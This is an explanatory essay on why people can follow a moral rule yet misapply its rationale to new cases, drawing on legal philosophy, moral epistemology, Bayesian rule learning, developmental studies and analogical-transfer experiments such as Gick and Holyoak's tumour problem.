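# Why people can follow a moral rule but fail to carry its reasons into a new case

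## What it means to have a rule without its reasons

People learn many moral rules from particular cases, and most of those rules have a reason behind them. Someone can apply a rule faultlessly where they learned it and still misjudge a new case to which the same reason applies. Legal philosophers have treated this as a problem about rules and their purposes, moral philosophers as one about understanding, and psychologists as one about applying what people learn in one situation to another. Researchers who train AI models on human-written norms now also face a version of this problem.

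A boy's parents, for example, tell him not to read his sister's diary because she writes things there that she wants to keep to herself. He leaves the diary alone. Later, his brother, who is just as secretive, leaves a phone unlocked, and the boy scrolls through the messages without feeling that he is doing anything wrong. Then his sister, in bed with a migraine, asks him to read her last diary entry aloud to her. He refuses because his parents told him not to read the diary.

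The boy makes opposite mistakes in the two cases. "Do not read your sister's diary" is a rule, a statement of what to do or not do in a kind of situation. Its rationale, the reason that justifies it, is respect for what people want kept private. That rationale also applies to the brother's phone, but the boy doesn't apply it there, which is under-extension. In the sickroom, the rationale no longer applies because the only person whose privacy was at stake has asked him to look. He follows the rule anyway, which is over-extension.

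The diary, as his parents first explained it, is the source case, where he learned the principle. The phone and the sickroom are target cases, new ones to which it might apply. Psychologists use the same terms for analogies in general, and *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) adds that the source is typically the more familiar or concrete case. The phone case differs from the diary case in nearly every visible detail, with a screen instead of paper and a brother instead of a sister. These are surface features, details that can change without changing which reasons apply. The two cases share a structure, the relations on which the reasons depend (who does what to whom, by what means, with what effect). In both, one person reads another's words without permission and learns what the other meant to keep from him. The sickroom case has the same diary and the same sister but a different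 structure, because he now has permission.

Gentner and Smith (2013) write that every kind of analogy depends on shared relations, while concrete resemblances are optional. Analogical transfer means using what one learned in a source case to judge a target case with the same structure. A boy who relied only on surface features would make these two mistakes, though he could also make them for other reasons.

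### Why a rule and its rationale come apart

Part of the difficulty comes from the nature of rules. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991), a book on rules in law and ordinary life, describes a rule as a generalisation that picks out one feature and leaves out the rest. "No dogs allowed" on a restaurant door picks out being a dog and leaves out the differences between dogs, such as good manners or police training. The restaurateur's justification is that dogs tend to annoy people, but some dogs annoy nobody, and plenty of annoyance has nothing to do with dogs.

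So the rule covers both too much and too little. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, points out that the sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog (over-inclusion) and doesn't mention bears or pigs (under-inclusion). Similarly, a minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but it bars a careful fifteen-year-old and admits a reckless forty-year-old. A rule that fits perfectly when someone makes it can still misfire later, in circumstances nobody imagined. For example, a parent who made the diary rule in 1975 would not have had phones in mind.

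As Judith Wagner DeCew notes in her review of the book, Schauer does not regard such rules as defective. He is interested in what people do when following a rule would not serve its purpose. They can decide the case by the rule's justification, which means the rule was only ever a rule of thumb. Or they can treat the rule as a reason in its own right and follow it even where it defeats its purpose. Schauer calls this entrenchment, and he holds that a generalisation nobody entrenches is not really a rule. There are good reasons to entrench one. For example, a police officer ordered to ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles an hour does not get to decide what speed is safe, and we may prefer that officers don't make that decision.

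Over- and under-inclusion are properties of a rule's wording, while over- and under-extension are things people do. The diary rule is under-inclusive whatever the boy does, but he under-extends its rationale only if he ought to have gone beyond the wording, which needs to be argued. Schauer observes that widening the restaurant's rule to cover bears seems to assert more authority than waiving it for a guide dog, and he asks how far we should presume that rule-makers meant to leave out whatever they left out. The boy might say that if his parents had wanted phones off limits, they would have mentioned them. That argument might carry some weight in law, but it is a weak moral defence, because his brother's claim to privacy never depended on what the parents mentioned.

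Schauer confines his account to rules with a justification behind them and makes no claim about "ultimate" moral rules, so it fits the diary rule better than it would fit a principle that has no further justification. He also notes that a justification usually rests on a deeper one. This causes difficulty because which cases share a reason depends on how broadly the reason is stated. If the boy thinks the reason is that his sister's secrets are her own, it doesn't cover the phone, but it does if he thinks the reason is that people's secrets are their own. If he goes deeper and thinks the reason is that people are in charge of their own lives, it starts to cover borrowing a bicycle.

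Everyday moral rules also don't list their exceptions. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, treat sentences like "Lying is wrong" as generics. "Ducks lay eggs" is another generic, and it is true even though male ducks lay none. People easily go from accepting a true generic to accepting a false universal. In an experiment Lerner and Leslie describe, four-year-olds looked at pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. When asked whether all *these* gorps had curly hair, the children agreed on 21% of trials. When asked whether all gorps did, they agreed on 51%, with the counterexamples still in front of them. Adults in the study did not make this mistake, but Lerner and Leslie argue that adults are still prone to it, and that people come to accept false universal moral principles in the same way. The gorp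 experiment alone can't establish that claim about morality. If they are right, though, a child could turn "don't read your sister's diary" into "never read it, even if she asks you to" without being taught to.

### Knowing that it is wrong and understanding why

The boy knows that reading the diary is wrong. What he seems to lack is moral understanding: grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to judge similar cases and explain the judgement. The philosopher Alison Hills developed this idea in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates it as a set of six abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim (reading the diary is wrong) and *q* the reason it is true (she wants it kept private). Someone who understands why *p* believes both that *p* and that *q* is why, and in suitable circumstances can:

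1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. conclude that *p* from the information that *q*;
4. conclude that *p′* from the information that *q′*, where these are similar to *p* and *q* but not identical;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when told that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when told that *p′*.

The boy fails at the fourth item on the list. His brother wants the messages kept private, but the boy does not conclude that reading them is wrong. The list has no separate item for the sickroom case, where the right thing is to withhold the conclusion, but the idea extends to it easily. Bodlović and Kudlek (2024), in *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, describe grasping a reason as being able to change the facts of a case and see how that affects the verdict.

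Knowing *that* an act is wrong requires much less. The boy can know it by trusting his parents, without having any reason. Hills argues that understanding is closer to knowing how to swim, because people rarely get it from being told and acquire it by practice. More contentiously, she also separates it from knowing *why*. Bodlović and Kudlek illustrate this difference with Mark, who knows that plagiarising John's idea is wrong because it violates John's right to his property. Mark then misjudges a corporation that takes public property for itself. They argue that this mistake shows he does not grasp the reason, but it is hard to see how it could cancel what he knows about plagiarism. Similarly, the boy might explain well why the diary is off limits and still read the phone.

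In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa rejects the division and argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She says Hills's list, which stresses explaining and inferring, cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. This seems fair, since a boy who has had his own letters read may see the point about the phone sooner than one who can recite the reason. But a boy who keeps misjudging new cases would presumably lack some understanding on her view too, so the disagreement affects the diagnosis less than one might expect.

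Adults have the same trouble. Hills discusses Peter, a character from Karen Jones's work who is sincerely against sexism and can recognize blatant examples. He sometimes sees a subtler one when somebody explains it to him, but he can't work out for himself whether the next case is sexist. Jones concludes that he should have been willing to take the women's word for it. Peter still has some understanding of why sexism is wrong, since understanding comes in degrees, as Bodlović and Kudlek insist.

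### When a judgement counts as this failure

Someone can fairly be accused of failing to carry a principle into a new case only if they accept its rationale, the rationale holds in that case, and no other relevant difference between the cases explains their judgement. It is easy to make this accusation when one merely disagrees with the verdict.

Suppose the boy thinks the diary rule exists because his sister throws things when she is angry. His brother is placid, so he reads the phone. He has missed the point of the rule, but he has applied the reason he actually had, and applied it consistently. Or suppose that the brother had been passing the phone round the table to show off his messages. Then there is no privacy to respect, and nothing to extend. (For over-extension this second condition flips: the rationale must be absent from the new case, and the person must apply the rule anyway.)

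The condition about further differences causes the most argument. Bodlović and Kudlek discuss an example from Plato. One should return a borrowed weapon because one should repay one's debts, but the friend who lent it may since have become mentally ill. Someone who keeps the weapon need not have forgotten about debts, since the debt still exists but the danger outweighs it. A boy who read his brother's messages because he feared his brother might hurt himself would be in a similar position.

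Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, writes that any inference by analogy from one case to another is provisional, and one must check it against what one already knows about the second case. Declining to carry a principle over to a new case can therefore be good reasoning. Bodlović and Kudlek accept that opposite verdicts on two similar cases need not count against a person who can justify a moral difference between them. If the person cannot, they think the inconsistency usually reduces understanding but does not eliminate it. Philosophers still dispute whether diverting a runaway trolley differs morally from pushing a man into its path, so opposite verdicts on those two cases show little by themselves about a person's understanding.

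All three conditions concern what a person judges, and a person's actions are poor evidence of that. The boy might think "I shouldn't be reading this" and keep reading. That is weakness of will, acting against one's own judgement, and teaching him more about what privacy covers would not cure it. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) distinguishes weakness of will from a defect of understanding with two versions of a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price beyond what patients can afford. In the first, he can explain exactly why this would be wrong but does not see that as any reason to hold back. In the second, he concludes that he shouldn't do it, but the money tempts him into it anyway. Only the first man has a defect of understanding, and since his explanation of the wrong is impeccable, Dishaw thinks Hills's account leaves out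 seeing how a consideration bears on what to do.

Children's conduct can differ from their moral judgement. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, found that three- to eight-year-olds readily said they should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so. The three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they were not resolving to be fair and then giving in. Anyone who only watched them share would wrongly conclude that they did not think the norm applied to them.

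"Moral generalisation failure" is a convenient name for the cases that pass the test. The term describes a pattern in someone's judgements, whatever its cause, and is not an established diagnosis.

### Where the process can break

The boy's failure has at least four possible causes. One is that he may have learned the wrong scope: he heard the rule only in connection with a diary and concluded that it was about diaries. Another is that he may have the scope right but fail to recall the principle, because nothing about a phone on a kitchen table brings it to mind. Dishaw describes a similar failure in an adult. Xavier, a photojournalist, understands why it is typically wrong to cause people anxiety, but he is so excited about a dangerous assignment that he may not have thought about how the news will affect his family.

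The boy may also think of the diary but not see that reading messages is like reading it. To him, messages may seem more like a conversation overheard in the kitchen, and overhearing isn't wrong. Or he may never have had the reason, only a sentence his parents attached to the rule. This last possibility raises a doubt about the first condition of the test, since a child can sincerely agree that privacy is the point and still be unable to use that idea.

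These boys look identical to someone watching them, but a reminder would tell some of them apart. If someone mentions the diary, the boy who had merely failed to think of it will probably put the phone down, while another will ask what the diary has to do with it.

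## How people learn how far a rule reaches

A boy who asks what the diary has to do with the phone may have learned a narrower rule than his parents meant to teach him. Children hear a few examples of a rule, sometimes with a reason, and work out which other cases it covers. Many rules fit the same few examples, so children need some way of choosing among them.

### The size principle

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, take an answer from research on how children learn words. Suppose a child hears an unfamiliar word three times, and each time the speaker is pointing at a Dalmatian. "Dalmatian" is a better guess at the word's meaning than "dog", because if it meant "dog", it would be a coincidence that no poodle or terrier came up. The size principle is that when two hypotheses both fit the examples, the narrower one gains more support from them,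 and its advantage grows with each further example.

The same reasoning applies to rules. Let *h* be a hypothesis about which kinds of case a rule covers, and let |*h*| be the number of those kinds. If each example is a random pick from them, each kind has a 1/|*h*| chance of being picked, and a particular series of *n* examples has a probability of (1/|*h*|)^*n*.

Suppose the boy is choosing between two rules. The narrow one protects private writing on paper and covers two kinds, diaries and letters. The wide one protects private writing of any sort and covers four kinds, adding text messages and emails. His parents have told him not to read his sister's diary, a letter to his father or a cousin's diary. All three examples fit both rules. Their probability is (1/2)^3, or 1/8, under the narrow rule and (1/4)^3, or 1/64, under the wide one, so they are eight times as probable under the narrow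 rule.

Whether the narrow rule is now more likely also depends on how likely the boy thought each rule was before he heard any examples. By Bayes' theorem, he should multiply his earlier odds by the 8 to 1. If he had thought the wide rule four times as likely (odds of 1 to 4 for the narrow one), he should now prefer the narrow rule by 2 to 1. But suppose his parents had also told him that people are entitled to keep their thoughts to themselves. That reason applies to an email as obviously as to a diary, and it might have moved his earlier odds to 1 to 20. The same three examples would then raise the odds only to 8 to 20, or 2 to 5, and he should still prefer the wide rule.

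| Odds of narrow to wide before any examples | After one example | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 to 20 (he has heard a broad reason) | 1 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 8 to 5 |

After five examples about paper, even the boy who heard the reason should prefer the narrow rule. Parents who repeat the same sort of example to reinforce a lesson may therefore be narrowing it. A single example about an email would eliminate the narrow rule, under which such an example has a probability of zero.

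These numbers are invented, and they depend on how we count kinds of case. If text messages on each app count as a separate kind, the wide rule covers many more kinds and the examples support the narrow rule more strongly, even though nothing about privacy has changed.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are a random selection from everything the rule covers, which is why the absence of phones counts as evidence. But parents often comment on whatever has happened in the house. If the sister keeps a diary and nobody in the family owns a phone yet, phones would not come up whether or not the rule covered them. Both rules then account for the parents' comments equally well, the 8 to 1 becomes 1 to 1, and the boy should stay at his earlier odds of 1 to 4. Examples can still rule out a hypothesis that doesn't fit them, but more examples of the same kind add nothing. Much moral education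 probably works this way. A child who treats what happens to come up at home as a representative sample will end up with rules that are too narrow, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct.

The size principle is less helpful in explaining the boy's other mistake, refusing to read the diary aloud when his sister asks him to. Every example he has heard was about reading something without permission. A rule against reading without permission covers fewer cases than a rule against reading at all, so a learner who follows the size principle should favour the narrower rule. If the boy refuses anyway, it may never have occurred to him that a rule could depend on permission. The four-year-olds in the gorp experiment also went further than their evidence allowed, so learners are not always cautious.

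### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

Nichols and colleagues used the size principle to explain why many moral rules are act-based, Nichols's term in *Rational rules* for rules that prohibit producing a certain result but not allowing it to happen. "Don't steal" prohibits taking things, but it doesn't require people to prevent every theft they could. A rule about the outcome would cover both taking things and failing to prevent theft, so the act-based rule is the smaller hypothesis. If every example a child hears is of somebody taking something, the size principle favours the act-based rule.

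The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people saw examples of someone breaking a rule and then judged whether other cases broke it too. When the examples all had the form "X did A, which caused C", people extended the rule to different actions with different results, but not to someone who failed to do something that would have prevented the result. They counted such omissions as violations only if the examples had included some.

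These learners readily generalized beyond the particular acts and outcomes in their examples, but they stopped at one boundary that those examples had never crossed.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) points out that people had inferred an act-based rule from a single violation. Under the size principle, one example is only weak evidence for such a rule (the ratio in the diary calculation is only 2 to 1). One explanation is that people have an innate bias towards act-based rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have noticed that most of the rules they know are act-based and expect the next one to be too. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such an expectation an overhypothesis. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect a new bag to be all red after drawing a single red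 marble from it.

In the table's terms, the rules a person has already learned set the starting odds for how they read a new one. This is efficient, but a person brought up on act-based rules will presumably tend to read the next rule as act-based too, even if its reason is entirely about the outcome.

Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a participant who excuses an omission has not clearly applied the rule too narrowly. The experiments are better evidence of how people infer a rule's scope from examples than of whether they infer it correctly.

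### Learning principles instead of rules

Learning from examples can produce broad rules. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) try to explain how a child who watches a few people make a few decisions could form views about strangers in situations that nobody she knows has faced. They study how people weigh one person's interests against another's, for example when judging whether giving your brother a job is nepotism or a duty.

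In their model, a moral theory is a set of abstract principles about how to value other people, each with a weight. A person's utility, meaning how good an outcome is from that person's point of view, includes other people's utilities, and the weights determine how much each of those utilities contributes. The learner observes what people do, infers the weights that best explain it, and applies those weights to people she has never met.

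A few ambiguous observations from different settings can together show how far a rule reaches. For example, a girl sees her aunt hire a cousin over a better-qualified stranger. The aunt may be fond of that cousin, or she may put relatives first. Later the girl sees her aunt lend money to a brother after refusing a colleague. Neither episode is conclusive alone, but putting relatives first explains both, so the girl can now predict what her aunt would do for a relative who has just arrived from abroad. If she had merely copied her aunt's behaviour, she would have learned only to hire that cousin.

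In the model, learners also revise their own values. They move towards the values of people they care about, and they adjust their principles when these clash with their feelings about a particular person. Someone who gives outsiders little weight may come to give all of them more after befriending one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why attitudes towards same-sex marriage changed so quickly.

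The model's properties come from simulations, so they show that learning of this kind could work, but not that children learn this way. The simulated learner also has a considerable advantage over the boy with the diary, because she already has the abstract principles and only has to find their weights. He has to think of the principle first. If respect for privacy is not among the ideas he is considering, inferring weights will not lead him to it.

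The more recent *A computational theory of learning moral weights* also explains moral learning in terms of weights, but proposes that people learn them from results. When considering someone's welfare turns out better than expected, the learner gives that person more weight. A learner in a market that rewards cooperation with strangers would come to care more about strangers, without necessarily knowing why they matter.

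### What children take from a story

Adults often try to teach principles with stories, presumably hoping that listeners will remember the principle after they forget the details. Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) tested whether they do in *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*. They read four stories to 50 third graders (about eight and a half years old) and 54 fifth graders (nearly eleven), and gave the same stories to 28 adults.

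In one story, a girl called Kim is moving across the country with her family, who have very little money. She pays for petrol and should get $1.15 back, but the cashier, whose small son has just pulled down a stack of cereal boxes, hands her $5.15. Kim thinks about sweets and a doll she wants, then goes back in and returns the extra money.

Participants then read four short vignettes and chose the one whose message best matched the message of Kim's story:

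- Dawn stops for petrol on a long drive and learns that the next station is closed (same setting).
- Kim's family arrives and has a big dinner with her uncle (same characters).
- Theresa, whose family is also moving, pays the bill at a café after her father tells her to count the change (same actions).
- Rhonda, who is delivering groceries to a poor family, finds some chocolate bars left in the car. She is hungry and nobody would know, but she takes them in to the family (same theme).

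All the adults chose Rhonda, as did 59% of the fifth graders and 14% of the third graders. Across the four stories, adults chose correctly 91% of the time, fifth graders 45% and third graders 11%. Third graders scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they consistently preferred the vignette with the same actions. Most of them, for example, matched the story about returning extra change with another story about paying a bill.

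The gap between the age groups remained after Narvaez and colleagues accounted for reading comprehension. They list several possible explanations for the younger children's mistakes, including that the children never picked up the message, forgot it, or could not apply it to anything new, but they don't claim to know which is right.

In another part of the experiment, participants saw a list of seven possible messages for Kim's story, two of them correct, and picked the two that fitted best. Someone choosing at random would get both right about 5% of the time and miss both 48% of the time. Of the third graders, 22% got both right and 26% missed both. So some of these children could recognise the lesson when it was stated in a sentence, although as a group they did worse than chance at recognising it in another story. This resembles the boy's position if he can say that privacy matters but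 doesn't see that it matters here.

In this task, nobody asked the children whether Rhonda should keep the chocolate. A child who thinks Theresa's story is more like Kim's might still say straight away that Rhonda should hand over the bars. Failing to match themes shows that children represent stories concretely, but it is only indirect evidence that they would judge the new case badly.

Younger children can be even more literal. In *Explaining the moral of the story*, Walker and Lombrozo (2017) describe a 2008 study by Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta in which five-year-olds watched a television episode about tolerance. The characters fear a three-legged dog but eventually accept him. The children did poorly at picking the moral from a list and at picking another episode with the same lesson. When they put the lesson in their own words, they tied it to what had happened on screen, as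 in "You should be kind to three-legged dogs."

That lesson is true and fits the episode perfectly, but it is much narrower than "be kind to people who are different from you". The episode itself gives a five-year-old who has seen one three-legged dog no evidence that the point was wider. An adult infers the wider point mostly from knowing that television producers don't make programmes to improve the treatment of three-legged dogs.

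Other children drew a worse lesson. According to Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming*, many of those in Mares's research focused on the characters' fear of catching a disease from the dog, and one concluded that you should be careful not to get germs. That is also a fair reading of much of what they had watched. In a UC Davis account of later research on inclusion in children's television, one researcher observed that in twelve minutes of a programme, children often see nine minutes of exclusion or another problem and three minutes or less of the solution. If children weigh scenes roughly by length, they will give the problem more weight than the moral at the end.

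### Other places, other times and other authorities

A rule's scope can mean the kinds of act it covers, or where, when and under whose authority it holds. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel used the second sense to distinguish moral rules from conventions. On his account, people think hitting someone is wrong everywhere and always, whatever anyone in charge says, but think a school uniform rule no longer applies if the head teacher cancels it.

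Psychologists have argued at length about how to test this. In 2007, Daniel Kelly and colleagues challenged Turiel's view with a set of harmful actions. Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, object that some of these actions involved harm during military training or as a punishment, which many participants thought justifiable. A person who accepts such harm once an officer has approved it may not see it as unjust, so their answer doesn't show that they think morality depends on an officer's approval.

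Daniel Fessler and colleagues addressed this objection in a 2015 study of seven societies, including Californian cities, a Ukrainian town and a community of Tsimane' horticulturalists in Bolivia. They used acts that are much harder to justify, such as a man beating his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority approved of it, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

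People in all seven societies judged the acts less wrong when they were distant in space or time, according to the summary of the results in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022). Approval by an authority clearly softened the ratings in four societies, with a weaker trend in the same direction in the other three. Fessler and his colleagues call this pattern moral parochialism. They think people evolved to condemn wrongdoing mainly where doing so benefits them, which is usually close to home.

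Piazza and Sousa reanalyzed the same data by counting how many people had changed their minds. Depending on the society and the question, 77% to 98% of responses kept the original verdict that the act was bad, and 56% to 83% were no less severe than before. This suggests that most people are universalists about injustice.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, reply that they predicted only that people would condemn distant wrongs less, not that they would come to approve of them. If the changes were noise, about as many people should have become harsher as more lenient. On average across the societies, people who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one when an authority approved of the act, nine to one when it was long ago and eleven to one when it was far away.

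Both sides can be right, because one counts how many verdicts change and the other looks at the direction of the change. The later study by Holbrook and colleagues better shows the size of the effect. They questioned 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, using a nine-point scale on which 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad. The average rating for an ordinary, local wrong was about 2 in both cities. The largest shift was in Seoul, where acts in the distant past averaged 2.64, which is a real change but still a judgment that the acts were wrong.

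Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report experiments in which people treated agreement as evidence. The more consensus there seemed to be about a moral claim, the more inclined they were to think it universally true. This is a reasonable way to learn how widely a rule holds, but it can mislead a child who consults only his own family, because they may agree on a rule that others reject.

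The boy may believe that reading someone's diary is wrong in Seoul, was wrong in 1700 and would be wrong even if his head teacher encouraged it, yet still think the rule covers diaries and not phones. So passing Turiel's test doesn't guarantee that adults will extend the rule's rationale to an unfamiliar kind of act.

### Learning a strategy from its results

Some evidence suggests that adults learn general moral lessons from particular cases. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, 2026) gave people realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing the costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants made a choice and saw its outcome before going on to the next dilemma. Across four experiments with 2,328 participants in total, people changed how they decided over only 13 choices.

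In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and colleagues (2023) report that the change carried over from the dilemmas to people's answers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire about general moral views. They conclude that participants had learned something about morality and had not merely become better at the task.

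This counts against any claim that people only learn morals case by case, but it is quite compatible with the size principle. The dilemmas differed, but all involved a conflict between following a rule and counting consequences. A learner looking for the narrowest hypothesis that fitted them all would have had to settle on something fairly general. The third graders, by contrast, had to find a theme in a single story about one girl.

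Moreover, these participants learned a way of making decisions rather than the rationale of a particular rule, and they may not have understood why it worked. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* distinguishes between building a mental model of what each strategy would lead to and just attaching a value to whichever strategy has worked well. Someone who learned in the second way would have a general habit, but no more reason for it than the boy has for leaving the diary alone. Agreeing with general statements on a questionnaire is also different from judging an unfamiliar case well.

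### Whether a narrow inference is a mistake

If the boy has heard only that he must not read his sister's diary, and he concludes that the rule is about diaries, it is hard to fault him, because he inferred what his parents prohibited from what they said. Nichols's *Rational Rules* describes how people might learn, in a similar way, that anything not expressly prohibited is allowed. If the boy had learned that principle, he would think the phone was permitted. But a child who took every prohibition in its broadest sense might be afraid to look at a postcard on the fridge.

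*Learning social rules* accepts that this kind of caution makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but argues that it is not good enough for morality. On this view, a person who understands a rule asks what it is for. The paper compares this to learning the formula for the area of a parallelogram. Someone who sees that the formula works by turning the parallelogram into a rectangle will know which other shapes the same trick works on, while someone who has only memorised it will not. Likewise, anyone who asks what voting rights are for will struggle to find a purpose that applies to men and not to women. Learners who only absorbed what others taught them could never improve on it.

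This objection seems right, but it concerns what is actually wrong rather than what the parents prohibited. A child who applies the size principle to the examples he has heard can reason well about his parents' rule and still wrong his brother by drawing a bad conclusion about his privacy. We might call this a reasonable mistake and blame it more on the examples than on the child.

The excuse is weaker once he has heard the reason, as he had in the original story. If he took the reason to be about people in general and not just his sister, it should have made the wide rule the better guess, as in the second row of the table.

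In the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, people extended the rule to omissions when the examples included omissions, so the earlier caution was a response to the evidence rather than a fixed inability. Most adults have had far more varied examples of privacy than the boy has. A grown man who knows that he shouldn't open other people's letters, listen at their doors or read their emails has enough examples to infer the wide rule. If he scrolls through his brother's phone, narrow examples are not a plausible explanation.

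## Failing to notice that a known principle applies

A man may have learned from examples about letters, emails and closed doors that people's private words are their own, and still scroll through his brother's phone. He may not care, or he may think phones are different. But he may also not think of the principle while he is holding the phone.

To apply a principle they have already learned to a new case, people have to do at least two things. They have to recall the principle, or a case in which they learned it, and then work out how it corresponds to the new case. Being good at the second step won't help them if they never recall anything to match. Psychologists separated the two steps with a puzzle about a tumour.

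### The fortress and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. How can doctors destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to do damage only where they meet. Few people think of this unaided. In one experiment, 4 out of 50 students did (8%).

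Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator has mined them so that only small groups can pass safely. The general sends small groups of his army down different roads, and they all reach the fortress together. When students had this story in front of them, along with a note that it might help, 76% came up with converging rays.

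In a later experiment, 27 students had to rely on memory. They memorised three stories, including the one about the general, and wrote each one out in what they thought was a recall test. After a short break, they all tried the tumour problem. Twelve of them also read a sentence saying that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, without saying which one or how. Eleven of those twelve (92%) found the solution, compared with three of the fifteen (20%) who did not get the sentence.

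Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the usual results of these experiments and of a further set that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983. The first column below gives the results of the memory experiment, with the 8% from the earlier experiment for comparison.

| | Memory experiment | Typical result, 1980 and 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | about 10% |
| Story, no hint | 20% | about 30% |
| Story and hint | 92% | about 80% |

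The students in the last two rows, with and without the hint, had learned the story about equally well. On average, those with the hint had written down 32 of its 43 points and those without it 34. The success of the students with the hint shows that students who remembered the story this well could generally match it to the tumour. So the students without the hint most likely failed because they didn't think of using the story, and twelve of the fifteen said afterwards that they hadn't thought of it.

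We can roughly estimate the proportion *r* of the no-hint group who thought of the story. Suppose these students solved the problem at the same rate as students with the hint (92%), and the others at the same rate as students with no story (8%). The group's overall rate was 20%, so 0.92*r* + 0.08(1 − *r*) = 0.20, which makes *r* about 0.14, or two students out of fifteen. Based on the students' own comments, Gick and Holyoak thought that at most three had noticed the analogy, and perhaps only one.

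This estimate assumes that the hint only brought the story to mind. Gick and Holyoak point out that it may also have prompted students to think of the story more abstractly. Students who are trying to remember a story's wording may otherwise store it in too much detail to see its general point. The students with the hint also had only three stories to check, which made their search much easier than it would be in everyday life, where nobody can check everything they have ever learned.

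"Recall" is also a slightly misleading name for what went wrong. In another experiment, twenty students started on the tumour problem, stopped to read and memorise the fortress story, and then went back to the problem. On their return, 35% solved it without a hint and another 30% only after one, though they had hardly had time to forget the story. A boy could likewise hear about his sister's diary at breakfast and read his brother's messages that morning without having forgotten what he heard.

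Stating a principle doesn't necessarily help people notice when it applies. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that adding a sentence that spelled out the principle behind the fortress story made no notable difference. Having two stories helped more, and Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest that people may form a general rule from several examples. This is discouraging for parents who give one example and one reason and expect the child to think of the reason later.

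### What brings an earlier case to mind

If people often fail to recall the relevant case, what do they recall instead? In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had 36 students read 20 short stories mixed in with 12 others. A week later, the students read 20 new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Other students rated how sound each match was, meaning how well someone could predict the second story from the first.

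In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. There were four kinds of new story, and the table gives the version of each that went with Karla's story. The figures are averages across all the stories.

| New story | Students who recalled the original | Soundness (1 to 5) |
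|---|---|---|
| A sportsman shoots at an eagle and misses. She gives him feathers and he promises to stop. (Similar characters, same plot) | 56% | 4.41 |
| A country attacks its neighbour and misses. The neighbour sells it computers and it promises to stop. (Different characters, same plot) | 12% | 4.16 |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he shoots her down with them. (Similar characters, different plot) | 53% | 2.70 |
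| A country sells its neighbour computers in return for a promise, and the neighbour uses them to attack it. (Different characters, different plot) | 9% | 2.58 |

Changing the plot hardly affected recall, but changing the characters cut it from 56% to 12%. The soundness ratings followed the opposite pattern. The students mostly remembered stories by their surface features but judged how good a match was by its structure. Across the story pairs, recall and soundness ratings were practically uncorrelated.

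A shared plot helped recall more in an earlier version of the experiment, raising it from 25% to 44%, although shared characters raised it to 78%. In a further experiment, students who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their plots, which suggests that students had taken in the plots properly.

Gentner and colleagues explain the pattern with a computer model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". The model first makes a quick, crude comparison between the contents of the new case and those of every case in memory. It then carefully compares structures, but only for the few cases that pass the first stage, because comparing the structure of every memory would take far too long. As a result, a case with the right structure but different contents may never reach the second stage. If people's memories work like this, an unlocked phone will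 mostly remind the man of other phones.

### How far these results reach

Later research supports the basic finding. Novick and Holyoak (1991) note that researchers have often studied recall by comparing people with and without a hint. In a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the original comparison and again found that the hint helped. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) conclude that people sometimes recall a case because its structure is similar, but usually because its characters and setting are.

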